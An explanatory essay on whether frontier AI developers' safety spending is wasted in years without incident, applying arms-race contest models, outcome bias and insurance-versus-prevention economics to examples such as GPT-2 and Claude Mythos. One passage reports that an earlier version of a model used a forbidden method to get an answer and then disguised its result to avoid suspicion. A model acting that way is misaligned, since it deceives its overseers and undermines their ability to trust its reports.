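# Is AI developers' safety spending wasted if nothing goes wrong?

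## The trade-off between guns and butter, and what a safety budget contains

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use part of their money, staff and compute (the computing power needed to train, study, monitor and run a model) to make harm from those models less likely or less severe, and sometimes they hold a model back for the same reason. Safety spending covers all of this, including the delay.

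When safety spending succeeds, usually nothing happens. Suppose a developer keeps several hundred people on safety work for a year, runs expensive tests, postpones a release, and no disaster occurs. A critic concludes that the company overestimated the danger and that the same people could have built a better product. A defender concludes that the precautions worked, or that they made sense even if they turned out not to be needed. The absence of a disaster is consistent with both views.

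People often call weapons wasted when no war comes, and that argument is much older than the one about AI safety. Hardly anyone says the same of a fire-insurance premium because the house is still standing. The standard economic model for the argument about armies is the trade-off between guns and butter, but critics of idle spending tend to draw conclusions from it that it can't support.

### Guns, butter and opportunity cost

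In the guns-versus-butter model, a country divides a fixed stock of labour, land and equipment between "guns", meaning everything military, and "butter", meaning everything civilian. EconPort's *Production Possibilities Table*, from an online teaching handbook, gives figures for an imaginary country. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Share of resources in guns | Guns | Butter (pounds) | Butter given up per extra gun (pounds) |
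|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 19 | – |
| 20% | 6 | 18 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 10 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 13 | 12 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 16 | 7 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 17 | 0 | 7 |

The rows trace what economists call the production possibilities frontier, the set of combinations at which the country cannot have more of one good without giving up some of the other. The country gives up one pound of butter to go from no guns to six. That pound is the opportunity cost of the six guns, meaning the value of the best alternative use of the same resources.

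The amount of butter given up for each extra gun rises steeply, and the seventeenth gun alone takes seven pounds. EconPort explains that some resources suit butter better than guns, and that the country first moves those more suited to guns. OpenStax's textbook chapter *The Production Possibilities Frontier and Social Choices* applies the same reasoning to crime: a government could in principle pay for enough police to eliminate it, but the opportunity cost would be enormous. A safety budget probably works similarly. The first engineers to leave product work for safety would tend to be those with a gift for safety work, and the last would be people whose absence hurt the product badly.

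In this model, a country is wasteful only if it could make more of one good without making less of the other. If it makes 10 guns and 12 pounds of butter when it could have made 10 guns and 16 pounds, it has lost four pounds to bad organisation. Making 10 guns and 16 pounds wastes nothing, and neither does making 16 guns and 7 pounds, however militarised that country may look. OpenStax reserves the word "wasteful" for points inside the frontier. The right point along the frontier depends on what people want and fear, and OpenStax says economics "does not presume to tell a society what choice it should make" there.

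The table has no column for the chance of an invasion or for how ten guns would change that chance, and its figures would be the same in peace and in war. Accounts of the model often add that the money spent on guns was wasted if war never comes. That claim also assumes that guns are useful only in a fight and that the country could have known there would be no war, and neither assumption follows from the frontier.

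Critics of military spending have a stronger argument, which John Quiggin makes in *The opportunity cost of war (slightly updated)* (2015). He begins with President Eisenhower's remark that every gun made is in the end "a theft from those who hunger and are not fed". He then cites an estimate that one additional American combat soldier in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year in direct spending. At that rate, 35 soldiers cost about as much as the US aid agency's $70 million-a-year programme for education and social services there, which was credited with getting a million more children into school.

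Supporters of the war would reply that the soldiers were there to protect Americans, so Quiggin considers how many American lives the same money could have saved at home. Three soldiers cost $6.3 million. In a 2007 proposal on air travel, the Department of Homeland Security valued a saved life at $3 million or $6 million. Even at the higher value, he argues, spending the $6.3 million on domestic security could have saved one American life a year.

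This is an argument that the money is wasted, whether or not one accepts the figures, because it includes both another use for the money and a reason to think that use would do the same job better. Everything anyone buys uses money that could have gone to something else, so that fact alone doesn't show waste. For an AI developer, butter would be more capable models, lower prices or an earlier release. A critic who points to these has shown that safety has a cost, but still has to show that the benefits of safety were smaller than that cost.

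### Three things "wasted" can mean

Someone who calls last year's safety budget wasted may mean that the money is gone, that it changed nothing, or that spending it was a mistake, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

OpenStax's *Key Terms* defines sunk costs as "costs that we make in the past that we cannot recover". The price of a non-refundable train ticket is sunk whether or not the traveller catches the train. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, tells officials to ignore sunk costs when deciding what to do next, but still to ask whether the things already paid for would do more good elsewhere. Last year's safety salaries are sunk, but so is last year's advertising, and nobody calls the advertising a waste for that reason alone. If "wasted" means only that the money cannot be recovered, the charge that safety spending is wasted is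 almost always true, but it does not help a board set next year's budget.

The claim that the money changed nothing is more serious. What Works Growth's *Understanding additionality and deadweight* illustrates it with a policy that exempts local firms from business rates, a property tax, to create jobs. Firms open and expand, but some of them had planned to do so anyway. If those firms received 30% of the tax relief, that 30% did nothing for employment. To find the figure, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the policy. What Works Growth stresses that this is hard because firms set up, move and grow all the time.

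Officials call that 30% "deadweight". Economists also use the word more strictly, for a loss that benefits nobody, and this sense is more useful for AI safety. An hour spent in a traffic jam is deadweight because nobody gains from it. A parking fine is a transfer because the council receives the driver's money. The tax relief in the example did not create the jobs it was supposed to, but the firms kept the money, so in the strict sense it was also a transfer. Safety spending is therefore deadweight only if it benefited nobody inside or outside the company.

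A filter against misuse has no effect in a year when nobody tries to misuse the model, but from outside, that year looks the same as one in which the filter stopped an attacker. For armies, there is at least some evidence of deterrence. Using data on pairs of countries, Benmelech and Monteiro found that higher military spending reduces conflict between states, although even sharp increases deter only modestly more. Some years were therefore peaceful partly because of guns that nobody fired, so a critic cannot infer from the peace that the guns had no effect.

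The remaining claim, that the spending was a mistake, depends on when one judges it. Judging a decision *ex ante* means judging it by the odds before anyone knows the outcome, while judging it *ex post* means looking back at what happened. A commuter who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, then comes home dry, has carried it for nothing ex post. Taking it was still sensible ex ante, and most people would do so again on the same forecast.

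Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested how well people separate these two judgements. They quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who saw a decision as a bet whose quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". In their first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. If the figure of 70 applies to those who survive, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years of life, against 10 without it, as well as relief from pain. It therefore looks like a good bet whether or not this particular man survives.

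On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although they had been told to rate the quality of the thinking. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they favoured the version with the good outcome 44% of the time and the version with the bad outcome 9% of the time. Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, found the same effect.

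Baron and Hershey also found that, in gambles for money, people thought less of a choice when the option the chooser had turned down would have paid off. A cautious developer turns down the option of spending less on safety, and after a quiet year it is easy to imagine that this would have turned out fine. Anyone defending the safety budget should therefore expect it to look worse in hindsight than it deserves, even to a fair-minded judge.

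Outcomes do provide some evidence, though. Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably learn something from the result, especially when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. The public is in roughly this position with an AI company. A run of similar cases can also reveal something about the odds, just as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck gradually reveal the proportion of red cards. A single year in which nothing goes wrong is like one draw, so it reveals little about the odds.

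Whether safety spending is a good bet also depends on whose losses are counted. An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's decision that falls on people who had no part in it. *The Green Book* gives pollution as a typical harmful example and education as a beneficial one. Similarly, a driver who has the brakes serviced pays the whole bill, but part of the benefit goes to pedestrians. The service might be poor value for the driver alone but very good value for the driver and pedestrians together. A safety budget could likewise lose money for the developer and still be a good decision if enough of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people.

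### What the money goes on

OpenAI's published policies give a fair idea of the harms that developers have in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. The work against these harms falls into seven kinds:

- Alignment research tries to prevent models from acting against the intentions of the people who build and use them, e.g. by deceiving them or by cheating at a task.
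- Testing for dangerous abilities aims to prevent a developer from releasing a model without knowing that it could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon.
- Safeguards against misuse, such as filters and trained refusals, should stop people from getting that kind of help from a model that is able to give it.
- Monitoring is there to catch harmful behaviour in a running model before it does serious damage.
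- Security measures keep models away from systems they have no business touching, and keep thieves away from the models.
- Outside assessment guards against dangers that a developer's own staff have missed or would rather not report.
- Delay prevents a model's abilities from getting ahead of all the other precautions.

These kinds of work depend on one another. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At a "Critical" threshold, the company also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A test result can therefore lead to spending on safeguards and a delay until they are ready.

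In the summer of 2026, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed its training of new models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while it strengthened monitoring and security. Of everything on the list, delay is closest to butter forgone, because it requires no direct payment but means that research and sales come later or never.

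Outside assessment also requires more than a fee. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers had a say in which of that information METR could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that the company accepts such scrutiny because independent organisations bring perspectives and methods that its own teams lack.

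Some of these items would be in the budget even if nobody feared a catastrophe. A company with valuable models has to protect them from thieves, and customers will not keep paying for a model that cheats at its tasks. An AI company's spending is therefore hard to divide cleanly into guns and butter.

There are three views of safety spending in a year when nothing goes wrong. The first is that it resembles idle arms and is lost if the danger never appears. This comparison is closest for contest spending, where parties set costly inputs against one another, as *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) describes conflict. The second is that the spending is prevention, similar to insurance, and that the odds beforehand should decide whether it was worth the price. The third is that safety work pays for itself in ordinary years, whether or not there is a disaster. Supporters of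 these views disagree about what the money buys, whether anyone can see its effect, who bears the loss when something goes wrong, and how much spending the danger can justify.

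## The case that unused safety spending is wasted, as idle arms are

Economists who study conflict think that armies, including those that never fight, are largely wasteful because each side's weapons mostly cancel out the other's. To argue the same about AI safety spending, a critic would have to show that something cancels out the safety work too.

### How two rivals use up half the prize

Suppose two neighbours, A and B, both want a strip of land worth 100. Each decides how much to spend on arms, and neither gets that money back. In the simplest version of what economists call a contest, each side's chance of getting the land equals its share of all the arms. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A's chance is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its expected gain is

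100 × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

One more unit of arms raises A's chance of winning by *b*/(*a* + *b*)². That is worth 100 × *b*/(*a* + *b*)² to A and costs 1, so A keeps adding arms until 100 × *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. B does the same until 100 × *a*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if *a* = *b*. Substituting *a* for *b* gives 100/(4*a*) = 1, so *a* = 25. In general, for a prize worth V, each side spends V/4.

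| A spends | B spends | A's chance | A's expected gain | Left for both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| 0 | 25 | 0% | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 25 | 29% | 18.6 | 65 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 | 62% | 21.5 | 35 |

At 25 each, the two sides have spent half the value of the land, and their chances are the same as if neither had bought arms. Both would prefer that neither had any. But if B is unarmed, A can take all the land for the price of a single unit, and B knows this.

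Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider neighbours who settle without fighting. If they divide the land in proportion to their arms, each still spends 25 on arms. If they divide only half the land that way and share the other half equally, each spends 12.5 and ends up with 37.5. In what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society, they split the land equally regardless of their arms, so they buy none and keep 50 each.

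That last arrangement is fragile when war does little damage. If war would destroy 60 of the 100, an attacker who surprised an unarmed neighbour would get about 40, less than the 50 from sharing. If it would destroy only 20, the attacker would get about 80.

### What arming costs

Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2022), in *Trade, Insecurity, and the Costs of Conflict*, count weapons as a cost even if nobody deploys them, because they add nothing to what people consume and use resources that could have added to it. Weapons may well make their owner safer, but they typically make someone else less safe "in a zero-sum fashion". Countries can sometimes avoid this cost. France and Germany fought two extremely destructive wars in the twentieth century, yet by the end of the century they spent virtually nothing guarding against each other.

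Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military spending in 2023 at over $2 trillion, about 2.3% of world GDP. They cite estimates that taxes cause losses of 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP by distorting people's choices, and that trade barriers cause losses of 0.01% to 0.2%. Military spending is therefore near the top of the range for taxes and more than ten times the highest estimate for trade barriers, even without counting the damage from wars.

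Coe and Dalton, in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, compare the cost of preparing for war with the cost of war between 1960 and 2008. They measure the cost of arming by adding up military budgets. To estimate the cost of war, they value each battle death at 150 times annual income per head in the dead person's country, and multiply by a factor that covers everything else a war destroys. They take this factor from the few wars whose full cost someone has estimated, chiefly the American war in Iraq and the Iran–Iraq war, and choose it so that it is more likely to be too high than too low. Arming still cost about three times as much as war on their main method, and 1.09 times as much on the assumptions least favourable to their conclusion. They call the finding tentative, which seems right given how few wars it depends on.

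Coe and Dalton add that rivals could in principle reduce their forces in step, keep the same balance of power, and save the money. A and B would each go from 25 to zero.

A defender of armies would object that this comparison leaves out the wars that arming prevented. If deterrence worked well, one would expect high arms spending and few wars, which is roughly what Coe and Dalton found. They answer that extra arms embolden the country holding them as much as they deter its opponent. They also argue that when both sides hold more arms, peace becomes more expensive and war more tempting. But their reasoning is theoretical, and other theorists have described conditions in which arms do keep the peace.

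### Weapons that keep the peace without firing

In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) models two states that repeatedly choose how to divide their resources between military power and the things they actually want, and whether to attack each other. He proves that, under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which neither state ever attacks, because each has enough arms to deter the other. The weapons are never used, but if one state scrapped its weapons, the other could have a reason to invade.

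Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, calculates how many unused weapons it can take to deter an attack. In Powell's model arms last for one period, like a year's pay for soldiers, while in Fearon's they accumulate, like tanks. An attacker wins if it has a large enough advantage in numbers. One state could build an extra unit and attack before the other can respond, so both states build until one extra unit would not be enough to win.

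If an attacker needs three times as many units as the defender, one unit each is enough to deter an attack, because building a second would give a state only a two-to-one advantage. The states stop at two units each if an attacker needs twice as many, and at eleven each if it needs only 1.1 times as many. This assumes that the states are patient and that reaching the safe level is not so expensive that they would rather fight at once. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, likewise find that deterrence takes few arms when defenders have a large advantage.

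Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, note that 26 of 196 countries have no army, although treaties protect seven of these. They find that two unarmed countries can remain at peace if war would be destructive enough, enough of their wealth is secure, and they are similarly rich. Otherwise one of them, more likely the poorer, may find it worthwhile to arm and attack. In those cases peace without arms is not possible, so judging an army's cost against it makes the army look worse than it is.

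Deterrence costs money even when it works. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), a state that pays for deterrence gets less out of the status quo, so it has more to gain from war, and its rival has to arm more heavily in turn. Deterrence is also hard to prove. Kugler, Organski and Fox, in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, thought that nobody could establish directly whether nuclear weapons were deterring anyone, and that the best one could do was check whether the conditions for deterrence were present.

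The same arms can be a waste for two countries together and a good purchase for each of them. Together, A and B are 50 worse off than if neither had armed. But if A alone disarms while B keeps its 25 units, A's expected gain falls from 25 to zero. Neither calculation depends on whether anyone fires the weapons, and the 50 would be just as wasted in a war. Arms are deadweight to the extent that rivals' spending cancels out, so disuse alone doesn't show that they were wasted.

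### The argument against caution in AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples are medicine, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also lists the "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of what he describes as a long campaign against technology. Axios commented in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) that he would have had a powerful argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had stopped before that list.

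Andreessen also cites a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates. At that rate, for every dollar a developer loses by delaying a useful model, other people lose about $49, so the developer's own accounts would greatly understate the opportunity cost of caution. Defenders of safety spending should accept this point, but they can reply that the accounts would also understate the harm from an accident, since most of it would fall on other people too.

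Critics often cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of caution that achieved nothing. The Decoder tells the story in *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In February 2019, OpenAI announced that the model could write convincing fake news and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Some researchers considered this a wise precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released progressively larger versions from May and the full model in November. By then, the feared harms had not appeared and alternatives to GPT-2 were already available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release had been particularly useful "because the work is very easily replicable", but she thought it might set a precedent.

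The example came up again in 2026. Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes, to selected organisations that would use it for defence. When the company later added guardrails and opened Mythos to paying customers, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reminded readers of 2019 in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* and wrote that Anthropic had "once again played the media like a fiddle". Marcus is hardly an ally of Andreessen, though. He objected that a company which had warned about frontier models was now racing everyone else to build them.

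None of these critics describes safety spending as one side of a contest, so this is a reconstruction of how the economic version of their argument might go. A developer holds back a dangerous model, which hurts both the developer and the people who would have used it. Within months a competitor builds and releases something similar, so the danger arrives anyway. The competitor's release cancels out the developer's caution, much as B's guns cancel out A's, and the users gain nothing by waiting.

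In this version of the argument, Huyen's point about replication matters more than the absence of harm. Even if GPT-2 had been dangerous, withholding it would have achieved little if others could soon copy it.

The absence of harm is evidence against OpenAI's fears in 2019, especially since people could have misused the versions of GPT-2 that were already out. But GPT-2 was a weak model, so its record is a poor guide to much stronger ones. The Decoder reports that in a test on security holes in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Simon Willison, a software developer and commentator, said that calling a model too dangerous to release "is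 a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was justified in this case.

A temporary lead can also be valuable. The law firm CMS's article *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* mentions fears that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could reach a similar level within six months. If the organisations with early access spend those months repairing their software, a rival's release will do less damage, and so will undo only part of what the delay achieved. It is harder to say what anyone could have repaired in 2019 while OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back.

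### Faults, models and attackers

Much of a safety budget is not spent against an opponent who can respond by spending more. For example, a model that sometimes misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files will not do so more often because the developer has hired more testers.

To apply the contest formula to safety spending, suppose a fault threatens to destroy something worth 100 and has a fixed strength of 25, the amount that B spent on arms. A developer that spends nothing is certain to suffer the loss, while one that spends 25 has an even chance of preventing it, so it saves 50 on average and comes out 25 ahead. Its outlay and odds are the same as A's in the arms contest, where the two sides together ended up 50 worse off than if neither had armed. The results differ because the fault existed before the developer spent anything, does not grow in response, and has no owner whose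 losses offset the developer's gain. Whether real safety work is this effective is a separate question that depends on the odds, as with any kind of prevention.

Misaligned models are a less clear case, because a capable model can work against the people who check it, even though it is not a rival state with its own budget. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had obtained an answer by a forbidden method and then tried to make its result look inaccurate to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found such problems less often in the final version than in earlier models, but warned that a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong.

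If monitoring has to improve whenever models do, some safety spending will only keep pace with the models, as in an arms race. But a rival state pays for its own weapons, while a developer pays for both the monitoring and, through its product budget, the new abilities that require it. It would therefore make sense to count the extra monitoring as part of the cost of a more capable model.

Human attackers are the closest thing AI developers face to a hostile army. Skaperdas and Vaidya apply their definition of conflict to crime and crime-fighting as well as to war. When a developer blocks one way of misusing a model, attackers look for another, and they can use AI to do it. Just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI which finds security holes for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes". Filters against misuse and protection against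 theft are therefore the parts of a safety budget that most resemble arms.

Even there, attackers cannot undo all of the work. Once engineers have properly fixed a hole in software, attackers have to find another, which takes time and skill. Some may not try, and the defence that deterred them will then look idle.

France and Germany could agree to stop guarding against each other, but no developer can sign a treaty with every thief and fraudster. The relevant comparison is therefore the case in which A disarms alone and ends up with nothing. A world without attackers would be cheaper, but a developer can't bring it about by cutting its security budget.

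### The race for capability

Of the large parts of an AI developer's budget, spending on more capable models probably most resembles an arms race. Developers compete for many of the same customers, and if they all doubled their spending on training, their ranking might stay much the same.

Skaperdas and Vaidya call a competition "pure conflict" if the parties set costly inputs against one another and those inputs bring no benefit to outsiders. Wars usually come close to meeting both conditions. A contest for promotion inside a firm meets only the first, because employees who work harder to beat their colleagues also produce more for the firm. Sport is similar, since spectators enjoy a better match when the players try harder.

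The capability race clearly meets the first condition. Andreessen would say it fails the second, since he describes markets as "positive sum, not zero sum", and he is at least partly right. Suppose two developers each spend 25 to win business worth 100. If their spending also gives users improvements worth 80, society is 30 better off, even though the spending didn't change who won. If the improvements are worth only 10, society is 40 worse off. This example leaves out any danger the race creates for outsiders, which formal models of races between developers do include.

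The balance probably differs by kind of spending. Research that makes a model better at medicine benefits patients whichever company does it. Paying a large sum to release the same model two weeks ahead of a rival benefits people outside the company much less. Offering higher salaries to lure researchers from a competitor mostly transfers money to those researchers.

Lobbying is closer to pure conflict because each side spends to persuade the same officials, although their arguments can sometimes help the officials find the truth. Skaperdas and Vaidya expect that regulators who come to think like the companies they regulate will be an even bigger problem for AI than in the past.

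Safety work can become part of this competition too. If a developer publicises its model's dangers mainly to look more advanced or more responsible than its rivals, those rivals can respond with their own announcements, and the efforts will largely cancel out. Marcus suspects Anthropic of something like this. If he is right, the publicity is contest spending, but any security holes that people repaired in the meantime are still a benefit.

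Competition also affects how much is lost when a model is delayed. A developer that delays alone may lose customers, but much of what it loses goes to a rival. If all the leading developers delayed by the same amount, their positions would stay roughly the same, as in the matched arms cuts that Coe and Dalton describe. Users would still have to wait for whatever good the new models could do, which is the loss that worries Andreessen.

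## The case that safety spending is prevention and should be judged by the odds

Safety work doesn't provoke faults in a model the way military spending can provoke a rival state to arm, so it is closer to spending on protecting a house or one's health. The economics of such spending goes back to Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's 1972 paper, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. By their definitions, most safety spending is not insurance, although its defenders often call it that.

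### Insurance, loss reduction and prevention

Ehrlich and Becker distinguished three things that someone facing a possible loss can buy. Market insurance pays the holder if the loss occurs but doesn't change the chance of it. Loss reduction, which they called self-insurance, makes the loss smaller if it occurs. Prevention, which they called self-protection, makes the loss less likely. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, give sprinklers and seat belts as examples of loss reduction, and stronger doors and window bars as examples of prevention. Good brakes do both, because they make a crash less likely and less violent.

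| Kind of spending | Example | If the bad event comes | If it does not come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Tanks | They may win the war or limit the defeat | They may have deterred an attack, or nobody was going to attack |
| Market insurance | A fire policy | The holder receives money | The holder receives nothing, and the premium helps to pay other people's claims |
| Loss reduction | Sprinklers | The loss is smaller | The holder has only the cost |
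| Prevention | Safer wiring | The loss is as large as ever, and the money is gone too | The spending averted the event, or the event was not going to happen |

Arms can do good whether or not an attack comes, since an army can deter an attack or fight one. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) therefore study both prevention and loss reduction as ways for a country to pursue security.

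Prevention succeeds only when nothing goes wrong. After a house fire, the owner can point to an insurance payout or to the rooms that sprinklers saved, but an owner who paid for safer wiring and had a fire anyway has no benefit to point to.

Calling safety spending "insurance" makes it look better than it is in one respect. When a house does not burn, most of the premium goes to people whose houses did burn, so it is largely a transfer. The hours engineers spend preventing something that was never going to happen don't go to anybody.

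Calling safety spending "insurance" is also unfair to it. Insurers have to cover their own costs, so their customers pay in more than they get back on average. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, include this surcharge in their model as a "loading factor" and argue that going without insurance can be rational even for people who dislike risk. They mention that only 17% of California's homeowners had earthquake insurance. Prevention carries no such surcharge, and if it is effective enough, it saves more than it costs on average.

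Most of a frontier developer's safety work is probably prevention. Alignment research, filters against misuse and protection against theft are all attempts to prevent harm. A plan to withdraw a model quickly once it has started to do damage would be loss reduction.

Monitoring could be prevention or damage limitation, depending on what one counts as the bad event. If the event is a model starting to misbehave, monitoring only limits the damage, but if the event is a disaster, monitoring makes it less likely. Smoke detectors are ambiguous in the same way. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) lists them under prevention, although they don't stop a fire from starting.

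Courbage and colleagues use the related term "precaution" for a prudent, temporary measure taken while a risk is imperfectly known and more information is on its way. A developer that delays a model until its tests are finished is taking a precaution in this sense, and part of what it gains is the information.

### Which kinds of protection replace each other

Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance and loss reduction are substitutes. Both make the loss smaller for the person who bears it, so when insurance becomes more expensive, people buy less of it and spend more on measures such as sprinklers.

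Insurance can encourage prevention, but it can also discourage it. Suppose a warehouse worth $1 million has a 10% chance of burning down this year, and $10,000 of new wiring would cut the chance to 6%. For an uninsured owner, the wiring lowers the expected loss by $40,000. If the owner has full insurance at a fixed premium, the insurer bears the loss, so the owner has no financial reason to replace the wiring. Economists call this moral hazard.

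But suppose the insurer inspects the building and lowers the premium from $100,000 to $60,000, leaving aside the insurer's own costs. The owner now saves $40,000 for certain, whereas an uninsured owner might pay for the wiring and lose the warehouse anyway. Insurance can therefore lead people to do more prevention than they would without it, a result that Courbage and colleagues call surprising. According to Ehrlich and Yin, this depends largely on whether insurers monitor prevention and reward it with lower premiums.

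Insurers may not be able to do this for AI developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers frontier AI, says that how much insurers do to reduce losses depends partly on how large, frequent, novel and predictable those losses are. An insurer that has never seen an AI catastrophe has little basis for deciding how much to discount a developer's premium for a better safeguard.

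Prevention and loss reduction also tend to replace each other. In Ehrlich and Yin's model, with market insurance held fixed, people who find a better way to prevent a loss spend less on reducing its size. Similarly, a developer that trusts its alignment research has less reason to pay for monitoring. Spending less on monitoring is sensible unless the developer has overestimated its research, in which case it is dangerous.

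People may also count on prevention that they then fail to carry out. In a laboratory experiment by Mouminoux, Plantier and Rullière (2024), participants who knew they could later lower the probability of a loss chose less insurance, but those who had deliberately insured themselves less did not then put more effort into prevention. This is only a laboratory result, but it is a reason to be wary of a company that skips one safeguard because it intends to build another.

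### What the spending changes in a hundred cases

A developer, or several together, could spend $10 billion on safety to cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 10% to 6%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument, and the dollar amounts are a million times those in the warehouse example.

The spending reduces the expected loss from $100 billion, which is 10% of $1 trillion, to $60 billion. It saves $40 billion on average and costs $10 billion, for an expected net gain of $30 billion.

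Imagine 100 cases in which someone faces this choice. If the spending never causes a disaster, the cases divide as follows.

| Cases | Without the spending | With the spending | Gain or loss from spending, per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | No disaster | No disaster | −$10 billion |
| 4 | Disaster | No disaster | +$990 billion |
| 6 | Disaster | Disaster | −$10 billion |

The spending changes the outcome in only 4 of 100 cases. In the other 96, the money is gone and everything else is the same. The gains in the 4 cases total $3,960 billion and the losses in the other 96 total $960 billion, which leaves a net gain of $3,000 billion, or an average of $30 billion per case, as before.

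After a year without a disaster, nobody knows which of the first two rows they are in. The spending prevented a disaster in 4 of the 94 uneventful cases, or about 4.3%. A critic who says after such a year that the money made no difference will be right almost 96% of the time, even though the spending was an excellent bet.

These figures depend on the assumption that the spending never causes a disaster. But it could, for example if a monitoring system with access to everything a company does gave an intruder a way in. Suppose the spending prevented 5 disasters and caused 1. The chance of disaster would still fall from 10% to 6%, and the average saving would be the same, but the spending would have prevented a disaster in 5 of the 94 uneventful cases. In the most extreme case, it would prevent all 10 of the original disasters and cause 6 new ones, and it would still have made the difference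 in only 10 of the 94 uneventful cases, or about 10.6%.

The developer makes the same decision in all 100 cases, with the same information and odds. If the decision was good in the 4 cases where it averted a disaster, it was also good in the 90 where there was nothing to avert and the 6 where the disaster came anyway. To show that the decision was bad, a critic would need evidence that the developer was wrong about the odds or the stakes, or that there was a better use for the money, not just that the money usually makes no difference.

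The people responsible are likely to fare worst in the 6 cases that end in disaster. Baron and Hershey's work on outcome bias also found that a bad outcome made people rate the decision-maker as less competent and made them less willing to let that person decide for them. A safety team could therefore do everything right, be unlucky, and lose its authority when the company most needed it.

### Why more cautious people may spend less on prevention

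An average treats every dollar as equally valuable, but most people are risk averse and would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100. Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that people who are more risk averse will spend more on reducing the size of a loss, but not always more on preventing it. According to Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, theirs has become the second most cited paper on the subject.

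In Peter's example, someone has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. They can pay 30 in advance to cut that chance to 35%.

| | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prevention | 200 (35% chance) | 100 (65% chance) | 135 |
| With prevention | 170 (65% chance) | 70 (35% chance) | 135 |

Prevention changes neither the average nor the variance, the usual measure of how spread out the outcomes are. But it lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70, because a person who pays for it and is unlucky loses both the 30 and the 100. The less likely outcome without prevention is keeping everything, but with prevention it is this worst outcome. Peter shows that everyone averse to "downside risk", meaning risk concentrated where they are already poor, will turn the offer down.

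The general argument takes only a little algebra. Let *w* be a person's wealth, *L* the possible loss, *e* the amount they spend on prevention, and *p* the chance of the loss, which falls as *e* rises. Let *u* measure how much they value any given amount of wealth. They choose *e* to make this as large as possible:

*p* × *u*(*w* − *e* − *L*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − *e*).

The cost *e* appears in both terms because the money is spent whichever outcome occurs. One more dollar of prevention makes the good outcome more likely, but a more risk-averse person minds losing that dollar more in the bad outcome, which has probability *p*, and less in the good outcome, which has probability 1 − *p*. Greater risk aversion can therefore lead someone to spend either more or less on prevention. This problem doesn't arise with sprinklers, because each dollar worth spending on them leaves the owner better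 off after a fire.

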